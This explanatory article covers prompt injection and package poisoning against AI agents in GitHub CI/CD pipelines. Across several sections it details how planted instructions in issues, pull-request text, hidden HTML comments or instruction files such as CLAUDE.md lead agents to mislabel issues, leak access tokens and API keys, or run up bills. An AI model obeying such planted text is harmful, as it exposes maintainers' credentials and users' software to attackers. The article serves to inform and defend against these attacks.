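# Prompt injection and open-source code poisoning in AI-integrated software pipelines

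## AI agents and open-source packages in a software pipeline

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows it. Open-source code poisoning is an older attack in which the attacker adds malicious code to a software package that other people download and run. Both attacks now threaten the same projects, because software teams let AI agents sort bug reports, review proposed code and install packages. The agents themselves run on open-source libraries that thousands of other projects share.

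A software pipeline is the route that code takes from the person who writes it to the machines that run it. AI agents now work at several points along that route, and an outsider can target each of them.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, lets it do things like open a file or post a comment, and a model that works in a loop with a harness is an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's input: standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a note on which folders it may write to, the user's saved preferences, and finally the user's request. The model then either answers, which ends the loop, or makes a tool call, a structured request to do something like list the files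 in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model, which may make another call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A model's context is all the text it receives at one time, and after a few rounds that text comes from many authors. In the coding agent Claude Code, the context holds the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands and the project's instruction file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Teams use an instruction file, commonly named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to record conventions that the agent should know in every session. If the agent then opens a bug report, the context also includes text written by a stranger. Codex gives each item in the context a role that indicates how much weight it should have. But Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who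 Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that a model takes in instructions and data as one stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits.

The harness also determines what the agent may do without asking the user. Claude Code has a manual mode in which the user approves every file edit and command. In recent versions, though, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere.

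### From a repository to users' machines

A repository holds a project's files and their history. Most open-source projects keep theirs on GitHub, where only a few maintainers can change the code directly. Other people can open an issue, which is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a specific change to the code for a maintainer to approve. On a public project, this usually requires only a free account.

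Projects automate much of what happens next through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). Continuous integration builds and tests each proposed change, and continuous delivery packages and publishes the accepted ones. GitHub offers a CI/CD service called GitHub Actions. Maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists jobs to run when a particular event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. Each job runs on a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine that GitHub creates for that job.

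An AI agent runs in CI/CD as a step in a workflow. For example, a stranger opens an issue, the event starts a job, the job starts the agent's harness, and the harness puts the issue's text into the model's context. If the workflow is fully automated, no maintainer has looked at the issue by then.

The last stage is a registry, a public store of installable packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A release job uploads the finished package there, and users fetch it with a package manager, a program that finds and installs packages by name.

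### Credentials on the runner

A fresh virtual machine has no permissions on other systems, so a job needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, to act on them. Labeling an issue on GitHub requires a credential with write access to the repository, and publishing a release requires one that allows uploads. Calling a commercial model requires an API key, which works like a password for programs, and the vendor bills the key's owner.

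GitHub automatically issues each job an access token that works on one repository and expires when the job ends. The expiry offers limited protection. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that malicious code on a runner can send the token to an attacker's server and use it within a fraction of a second. Projects store their other credentials as "secrets", which GitHub gives to the jobs that request them. A stolen secret can keep working until somebody revokes it. Projects that publish to PyPI can avoid storing an upload key by using trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a short-lived identity token from the CI service instead.

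A job's access depends on the event that started it. An outsider's pull request comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under the outsider's own account. For these requests, a job started by the ordinary pull-request event gets a read-only token and no secrets, because it is about to run a stranger's code. Jobs started by a new issue or comment don't have these restrictions, and neither do jobs started by `pull_request_target`, a variant event that grants secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this event is safe by default because the workflow and the code it fetches come from the project's own main branch. It becomes unsafe when the workflow's author adds a step that fetches and runs the outsider's code. That mistake has led to several supply-chain compromises, and GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date for blocking the event by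 default in public repositories whose owners have no policy of their own.

A review agent needs a model API key, which is a secret, but the safe event withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection in live CI/CD workflows, points out that this gives a project a reason to choose the riskier event if it wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically.

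### How many projects use agents

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched public GitHub code for the ready-made components that AI vendors supply for workflows. They found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. One repository can hold several of these files.

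They also leave out agents that a workflow starts in other ways, such as with a typed command. This omission is growing. Vendors' ready-made components fell from 73.9% of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026). *GHAgentCI* surveyed about 196,000 active repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) each. Of these, 6,345, or about 3%, had run an agent workflow at some time, and 4,598 still had one in early October 2026. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. The agents mostly read what other people have written. Code review makes up 38.4% of the workflows and triage (labelling and sorting incoming issues) 34.4%, while only 5.7% write code.

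Of the workflows in the same survey that an issue or comment can start, 85% restrict which accounts may trigger them, but only 19% state explicitly what the job's access token may do.

Agents that developers run on their own machines are much more common. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025, when adoption was rising steeply.

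### Dependencies and install hooks

Most packages need other packages, called dependencies. A dependency is direct if the project lists it by name and transitive if it is included because another dependency needs it. *PyPitfall* (2025), an analysis of 378,573 packages on PyPI, found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies per package and 129.6 transitive ones, counting repeats. AI systems have even more. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that make up a typical AI stack and found 11,508 packages. These contain 309 million lines of code, in addition to the 82.6 million in the projects themselves. No team reads that much code, so in practice teams trust thousands of maintainers they have never heard of.

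Installing a package can also run code from it. An install hook is code that a package manager runs automatically during installation. Hooks have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but they also let malicious code run before the user has started any program. npm ran every dependency's hooks by default until July 2026, when version 12 switched them off unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Python is still more permissive. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk comes from packages distributed as source code, which may run a build script during installation. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends the pre-built format, known as a wheel, because the installer only unpacks it and moves the files into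 place. A wheel's code still runs as soon as a program loads it.

### AI libraries and the keys around them

Teams that build on language models usually install a model gateway library, an agent framework, or both. A model gateway lets a program call many vendors' models through one interface. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, covers more than 100 models, switches to another model when a call fails, and tracks costs. An agent framework supplies ready-made parts of a harness, so a developer can build an agent without writing the loop from scratch.

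Gateways attract attackers because a program that can call any vendor has to hold a key for each. The examples in LiteLLM's *Getting Started* place the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others in environment variables, which are named values that any code in the running program, including all the gateway's dependencies, can read. A thief can run up bills with a model key, and an Amazon cloud key may also give access to storage and servers, depending on its permissions. Such libraries are also attractive targets because many people use them. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM in 2026, people downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

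Agent frameworks also depend on each other. *ADK Arena* (2026) mapped the links among them and found that 14 depend on LangChain. It found that 74% of the links appear only in the code, so a team that checks only a package's declared dependencies would miss them.

### An example project

A small, hypothetical open-source Python library uses a language model to summarise server logs. It has one maintainer and reaches its models through a gateway. A triage agent labels new issues and looks for duplicates. For each pull request, CI/CD runs the tests and a review agent comments on the code. The maintainer writes most new features with a coding agent on a laptop. Once a version is ready, a release job builds the package and publishes it to PyPI.

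Nothing in this arrangement is unusual, and a stranger's text or code gets into every part of it:

| Place | What comes from strangers | What reads or runs it | Authority waiting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| New issue | Title, text, comments | The triage agent's model | A model API key; a token that can at least label and comment |
| Pull request, under review | Description, code, any instruction file in the proposed change | The review agent's model | A model API key; a token that can post reviews; often a command line on the runner |
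| Pull request, under test | Code, tests, newly added dependencies | The runner | Under the ordinary event, a read-only token and no secrets |
| Maintainer's laptop | Issues, web pages, other projects' files, installed packages | The coding agent's model, and the laptop itself | Whatever the maintainer's own account can do |
| Release job | Dependencies and build tools | The runner | The right to publish to PyPI |

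A maintainer's laptop is probably the most valuable target for an attacker. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command its user can, and a maintainer's commands reach the repository, the registry and quite possibly an employer's systems. Malicious code can also remain on a laptop, whereas a GitHub-hosted runner is discarded after the job.

The release job downloads build tools, and a poisoned one would run with permission to publish, even though the job contains no model and reads no comments. Trusted publishing removes the stored key that could be stolen, but code already running in the job may be able to request a short-lived one. A malicious release would then go out under the project's name to everyone who installs the library.

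The example library also sends text outward, to its users' agents. Nakibly and Babo observe that anyone can write an issue, which the maintainers' agents then read, while the maintainers write the project's README (its introductory page), which visitors' agents read. The library's users are therefore exposed to text from strangers, just as its maintainers are.

### Text that a model interprets, code that a computer executes

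In every row of the table, material from an untrusted source reaches a system that can take actions. An issue is harmless if the program reading it can't take any actions, and a malicious package can't steal keys from a machine that has none. Prompt injection and package poisoning are the same problem in this respect.

Prompt injection and code poisoning differ in what happens once the malicious content reaches its target. A computer executes code as written, without judging it, and any malicious lines that run have all the permissions of the program that loaded them. A model interprets text, so the same planted sentence may steer one model and have no effect on another, and an attacker can reword it and try again. What the text can do also depends on the tools that the harness offers, whereas poisoned code on the same machine can bypass the harness.

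A project can guard against poisoned packages by requiring one exact version and rejecting anything whose contents differ by a single byte. It can't do the same with bug reports, because they are useful for telling maintainers something new. An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a poisoned package. For example, a triage bot with command-line access might install the package because a comment asked it to.

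## How instructions hidden in data redirect a language model

The harness joins the developers' instructions, the user's request and any fetched text, such as an issue filed by a stranger, into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has produced an answer or a tool call.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) explain in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a single table converts each token into a list of numbers, so the word "write" gets the same numbers whether a maintainer or a stranger typed it. Later stages of the model add information from the surrounding text, and the model can often distinguish the task from the material to be processed, but nothing guarantees that it will. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block its execution,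 but ordinary language models have no equivalent.

### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) gave the attack a simple notation in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Let *f* be the model, *s* the instruction and *x* the data, and let ⊕ join two pieces of text. Normally, the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker replaces *x* with *x′*, built from the original data and the attacker's own instruction. The application then computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *x′*), and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the original one.

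The running example is a hiring tool. The instruction *s* is to say whether an applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming library, and *x* is the text of the applicant's résumé. A dishonest applicant adds a line to the résumé telling the model to answer yes.

The attacker in this definition is quite weak and can change the data but not the instruction or the model. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the instruction is worded or which model the application uses. Attackers on GitHub often know more, because anyone can read a public repository's workflow files. One in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests named the target agent's real tools or output fields.

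Liu and colleagues treat the known attacks as different ways to build *x′*. The simplest method appends the new instruction to the data. Others add text suggesting that the original task is finished or cancelled. Combining these methods worked best across the ten models and seven tasks they tested, all from 2023 or earlier.

The definition makes success measurable, but it assumes a clean split between instructions and data, which software work often lacks. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an agent whose developer tells it to read a bug report and fix the relevant issues. The report is data, but it is supposed to influence what the agent does, so the agent would be useless if it ignored every request in the data. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a workable policy has to identify the instructions inside the data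 and then decide which ones the agent should follow.

### From a translation trick to attacks through web pages

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of a failure in OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an order to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

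The software developer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He saw that programmers were building products by pasting users' text into a prewritten prompt, and he hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two such inputs and was still vulnerable. In April 2023, Willison added that such an interface looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

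In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the instruction where the application will later read it. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot helping a visitor read that page. They also attacked code-completion tools and described how an attacker could plant instructions in code that a programmer imports. They argued that once a model acts on fetched text, processing that text is similar to running a stranger's program.

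Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions work less often than they once did. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible lies. In one example from 2025, an email that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring claimed that the reader's AI assistant had authority to send an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests.

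### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's own safety training, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Willison (2024) objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under Willison's definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if it involves an application that joins trusted text with untrusted text.

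Prompt injection and jailbreaking also usually have different victims. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who breaks rules set by the model's developer. In the indirect prompt injections that matter for software pipelines, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

Safety training may not stop prompt injection, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and an injected request may look harmless. Adding a label to an issue or installing a package is fine when a maintainer asks for it, so the model would have to identify who made the request.

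Usage still varies. Greshake and colleagues used "prompt injection" for some attacks by users on content restrictions, and some researchers count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more trusted source.

### Roles are learned conventions

Vendors divide the context into roles to try to tell models who is asking. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user (the person's requests), assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (the results of tool calls, including fetched web pages and issues). The harness puts special markers around each part.

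According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), roles began as a formatting trick. Early models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. Users found that they got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue with named speakers. Vendors later replaced the names with formal markers and trained models to rank system instructions above the user's and to treat tool output as information, not commands. The model learns to do this from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

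Ye and colleagues tested how well the markers work inside the model. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each role's markers in turn, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on that activity.

Next they marked real user messages as tool output. The style of the text affected the probe's classification more than the label did. Across four open-weight models, the probe gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output.

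This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted request registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly. Only the text around the request varied, which suggests that the confusion helps cause the failure, though that text could also have affected the results in other ways. The largest of the four models had about 120 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the biggest commercial models.

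Better markers are therefore only a partial solution. Pant and colleagues note that an attacker can type copies of common markers into the data. A harness can remove these copies but not a style of writing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes markers, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary. Instruction files add a further problem because the harness loads them as guidance, even though an outsider may have edited one in a pull request.

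### Text that an agent receives and a person doesn't see

A person reading an issue on GitHub sees a rendered page, with headings, links and formatted code. Most agents receive the raw text from which GitHub produces that page, and the raw text can contain things that the page doesn't show. Nakibly and Babo looked for four ways of hiding text:

| Technique | Why a person misses it | Where it works |
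|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Web pages never display this kind of note | Everywhere, including GitHub |
| Invisible Unicode | Some characters in the standard set have no visible shape, and some of these can spell out a message | Everywhere |
| Coloured mathematical notation | The text has the same colour as the page background | Pages that render mathematical notation, including GitHub |
| Page styling (CSS) | The style hides the text or shrinks it to nothing | Package registries, documentation sites and editor previews; GitHub removes such styling |

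The styling trick can make a file misleading in one place but not another. A project's README might show all its text on GitHub but hide some of it on the registry page where people go to install the package.

About 3.4% of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments in the study contained hidden text, even after the researchers filtered out common automated markers. Most of it was ordinary, such as notes to human editors and commented-out text. A harness can delete HTML comments before they reach the model, and this stopped every attack when Nakibly and Babo replayed real ones. But some projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, and deleting the comments would break that coordination.

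Attackers don't always need to hide their text, because a fully automated agent may act before a maintainer reads the issue. A maintainer who skims a long error report could also miss a plausible sentence in the middle of it.

### A planted note that changes a label

Suppose the triage agent of the hypothetical log-summarising library gives each new issue one label from a fixed list, such as "bug", "question" or "documentation".

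A stranger files an issue that describes a real crash. Below the description, they write in an HTML comment that the maintainers have already reviewed the report and want it labelled "documentation". GitHub doesn't display the comment, so the issue looks like an ordinary crash report.

The new issue starts a workflow in which the harness fetches the issue's raw text, including the comment, from GitHub. The harness then assembles the context from the developer's instructions, a description of the labelling tool, the request to label this issue, and the issue's text marked as tool output. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the request to choose a suitable label is *s*, the crash report is *x*, and the crash report with the comment is *x′*.

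The model now predicts what comes next. If it treats the comment as part of a stranger's report, it will probably choose the label "bug". If it treats the comment as a decision by the maintainers, it produces a tool call with the issue's number and the label "documentation".

The harness checks the call before running it. The agent is allowed to use the labelling tool, the issue exists and the label is on the list, so the call passes. The harness sends it to GitHub with the workflow's access token, and GitHub records that the project's bot changed the label. A maintainer who filters for bugs won't see the crash report.

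The token was genuine and each program worked as its developers intended, so this sequence involves no break-in. The harness accepted "documentation" because it was a valid label that would have been right for some other issue.

The stranger could also have got the wrong label without giving any instruction, by describing the crash as a gap in the manual. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could be misled by this false data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can likewise corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

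### The SQL comparison and the confused deputy

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases that use the query language SQL. If a carelessly written website builds a query by pasting in a visitor's username, an attacker can enter a "username" that contains database commands. The database runs these commands because nothing in the query marks them as a visitor's input.

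Programmers have a reliable fix called a parameterised query. The website sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the username separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as a value, so it doesn't run any commands the username contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns against taking the comparison between the two attacks too far, because security staff who know SQL injection may expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data more clearly, adds the distinction on top of a system that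 lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

The NCSC's preferred comparison is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. The term comes from programmer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same folder. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the records.

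The user wasn't allowed to change the billing file, but the compiler was. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the system, and no way to keep them apart. The triage agent is in a similar position. It can label issues and the stranger can't, so the stranger gets the agent to label them.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed by replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

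This works because the compiler's code specifies which authority goes with which action. But a language model processes both parties' requests in one computation, and the resulting tool call doesn't record which sentence caused it. That is why David C calls models "inherently confusable".

### Whether the flaw can be fixed

Pant and colleagues went further than the NCSC and tried to prove that a complete fix for prompt injection is impossible inside an ordinary language model. They ask for a guarantee that meaningless differences in how untrusted text is written will never change a model's security decisions, such as whether to allow a tool call. For example, adding a string of nonsense characters shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval.

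Part of Pant and colleagues' argument concerns whether the model can tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible classifier that sees only the model's internal numbers has an error rate of ½(1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the numbers for the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. Overlap is certain at the input, where the same word has the same numbers whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers, which take context into account, they assume an overlap and support the assumption with measurements on one small model.

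Untrusted text must be able to affect a model's decisions. A model can't label an issue, for example, without using the issue's text. Developers can train the model on only a finite number of examples, while an attacker can reword a message in endless ways, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on all other messages.

The argument shows that training alone does not guarantee protection against prompt injection. It does not show that prompt injection is unavoidable, that every model has a wording that defeats it, or that an attacker could find one with reasonable effort. In the paper's small experiment, two models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques. The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce separation, such as a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, or an outside program that decides which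 tool calls to allow.

OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in their being usable, but it accepts much of the pessimistic case. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says that it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI says it can still make attacks rarer and more expensive. It trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, then trained the agent to resist what the attacker found. In its 2026 post, OpenAI reported that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused, but this can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

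The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can open free accounts and file issues can make 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls 99% a failing grade in security because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Willison also reports a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke them all, most of them more than 90% of the time.

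The stronger defense is to limit what a successful attack can do. OpenAI describes an attack as needing a source, a way to influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that is dangerous if an attacker controls it. A project whose agent has to read strangers' issues can't close the source, but it can still restrict the sink. David C of the NCSC similarly recommends ordinary software checks on the agent's actions, and suggests planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

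By that test, the example triage agent is fairly safe if it can only label issues, because at worst strangers could add labels that a maintainer can reverse. If the agent can also run commands on a machine that holds a publishing credential, strangers could publish releases under the project's name, and even a low rate of successful attacks becomes a concern.

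## Prompt injection against automated issue triage and code review

Review agents usually have more access than the example triage agent, and some start as soon as a stranger opens a pull request, before any maintainer has looked at it.

### From a pull request to a leaked key

When a stranger opens a pull request on the log-summarising library, a job starts on a runner. The job usually begins with a checkout, which copies the repository onto the runner. The copy is often the merge commit, the project as it would look if the maintainer accepted the stranger's changes.

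The harness then assembles the model's context from any instruction file in the copied folder, the request to review the change, and the pull request's title, description and code. If the model follows an instruction planted in this material, it makes a tool call, such as reading a file that contains a credential. The harness runs the call, and the model includes the result in its review, which anyone can read.

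An attack through an issue works the same way, but the checkout normally copies the project's own main branch, so the stranger controls only the text of the issue and its comments.

### Why the trigger matters

When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub gives secrets to workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` but not to those triggered by `pull_request`. It withholds them from the latter because `pull_request` runs the workflow file from the merge commit, which an outside contributor can edit.

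These rules protect against a stranger's code, but an agent can leak a key without running it. A workflow could keep the fork's files off the runner, as GitHub advises, and still be vulnerable because a model with access to secrets reads the pull request's description.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that refuses to fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target` unless the workflow's author opts out. It doesn't stop workflows that fetch the code with other tools or that start from a comment. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) describes a block on the event itself, from which owners can exempt particular workflows. Neither change affects a triage agent that starts when someone opens an issue.

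### Early demonstrations

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) showed that Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, was vulnerable to prompt injection. The repository's issue-triage workflow pasted each issue's title and text into an agent's prompt. The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token, and it could edit issues. Daelman's team at the security company Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with dummy credentials. They wrote an issue containing text that imitated an addition to the project's instruction file, and the agent wrote the credentials into the issue. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

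Daelman reported the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies but didn't name them. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread.

By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's ready-made workflow components run only when someone with write permission triggers them, but a project can change a setting to let anyone do so. Daelman found that when a project changed this setting for Anthropic's component, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token.

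In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a similar attack, Comment and Control, that worked on Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek reported that a crafted pull-request title made the Claude agent run commands and publish credentials as if they were a security finding. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needs no server to receive the stolen keys, because they appear on GitHub. An attack of this general kind had contributed to an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline before Comment and Control was published.

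### Testing attacks on live workflows

These demonstrations proved that the attack was possible but didn't compare models or ways of delivering the instruction. Isbarov and colleagues made both comparisons with GitInject, a program that attacks real GitHub workflows. For each run, GitInject creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow, and posts a malicious issue or pull request. After GitHub runs the job, GitInject checks what the agent did and deletes the repository.

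The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Some attacks were meant to steal credentials, and others to make a reviewer overlook a flaw. One was meant to get a list of the owner's private repositories, and another to run up the owner's bill. Only 23 combinations of attack and workflow were applicable, and 15 of these succeeded with at least one model. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

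A typical theft targeted the job's access token, which GitHub's checkout step saves by default in the copied repository's settings, where later steps can use it. An instruction in a pull request's description led OpenAI's review agent, running the small model gpt-4o-mini, to read the token and post it in a public comment, but the agent refused when it ran the newer gpt-5 or gpt-5.4.

The billing attack uses only permitted requests. The attacker fills the pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. Each pull request cost the project's owner $1.11 when the model complied. A refusal still cost $0.32 because the model had to process the text. The attack succeeded against all four providers' agents.

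The study covers projects that let agents respond to outsiders without a maintainer's approval, so a project that keeps the vendors' and GitHub's defaults is less exposed than the results suggest. For example, the Claude and Codex review workflows ran on the ordinary `pull_request` event, and GitHub would not give them a model key for a pull request from a fork. An outside attacker would mostly need a project that had loosened these defaults to give everyone automatic reviews.

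### Pull-request text and instruction files

The largest difference in the results came from where the attacker put the instruction. It could go in the text of an issue or pull request, or in an instruction file that the same pull request added. Isbarov and colleagues counted how many attacks of each kind succeeded, leaving out the billing attack:

| Model | Through issue or pull-request text | Through an instruction file |
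|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text, but seven followed the malicious instruction files. Only claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted both, but the billing attack still worked on claude-opus-4-7.

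The wording of the attacks doesn't explain this difference. In one comparison, the researchers used the same instruction, which told Google's agent to reveal its Gemini key, in two places. It failed in all five runs with each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded every time when it was in GEMINI.md, the agent's instruction file.

The harness causes this problem by loading the instruction file as guidance from the project's owner before the model sees anything else about the pull request. A model can treat the pull request's description as a stranger's text and refuse a suspicious request in it, but it can't distinguish an instruction file written by a stranger from one written by the owner. Anthropic's component includes an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and because the checkout copied the merge commit, that file may be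 the stranger's version.

Vendors can't simply tell models to distrust instruction files, because these files are useful only if the agent follows them. Newer models may be better at spotting a malicious file, but the evidence is mixed. The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the study resisted, but gemini-3.1-pro-preview, the most capable Google model tested, failed both tests. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

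Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, using workflows they wrote themselves. Attacks through the instruction file worked in every run on both sites. Attacks through pull-request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a pull-request description the same authority as an instruction file, but they didn't test this.

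### How much the test runs can show

With a given model, every attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Such uniform results are unusual for language models, so the researchers checked whether the results depended on the attacks' exact wording. They had another model write ten paraphrases of two attacks and tested them on claude-sonnet-4-5. All the paraphrases worked in an instruction file and none worked in pull-request text.

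Five runs are still too few to show that a model is safe. An attack that fails all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, at 95% confidence. An attack that succeeds one time in five would fail all five runs in about a third of such tests. The results also describe particular versions of the models and workflows. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, and some may since have been fixed.

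Running real workflows exposed errors that simulations would have missed. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three benchmarks that imitate an agent's tools, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Of these, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. Their predictions still matched the live results 79.7% of the time, more often than AgentDojo's, because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed.

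The benchmarks missed attacks because their simulated runners had no saved token to steal. The benchmarks could also predict a theft that a real runner's sandbox would block. None of the three was built to imitate CI/CD, so these errors don't make them poor tests of other agents.

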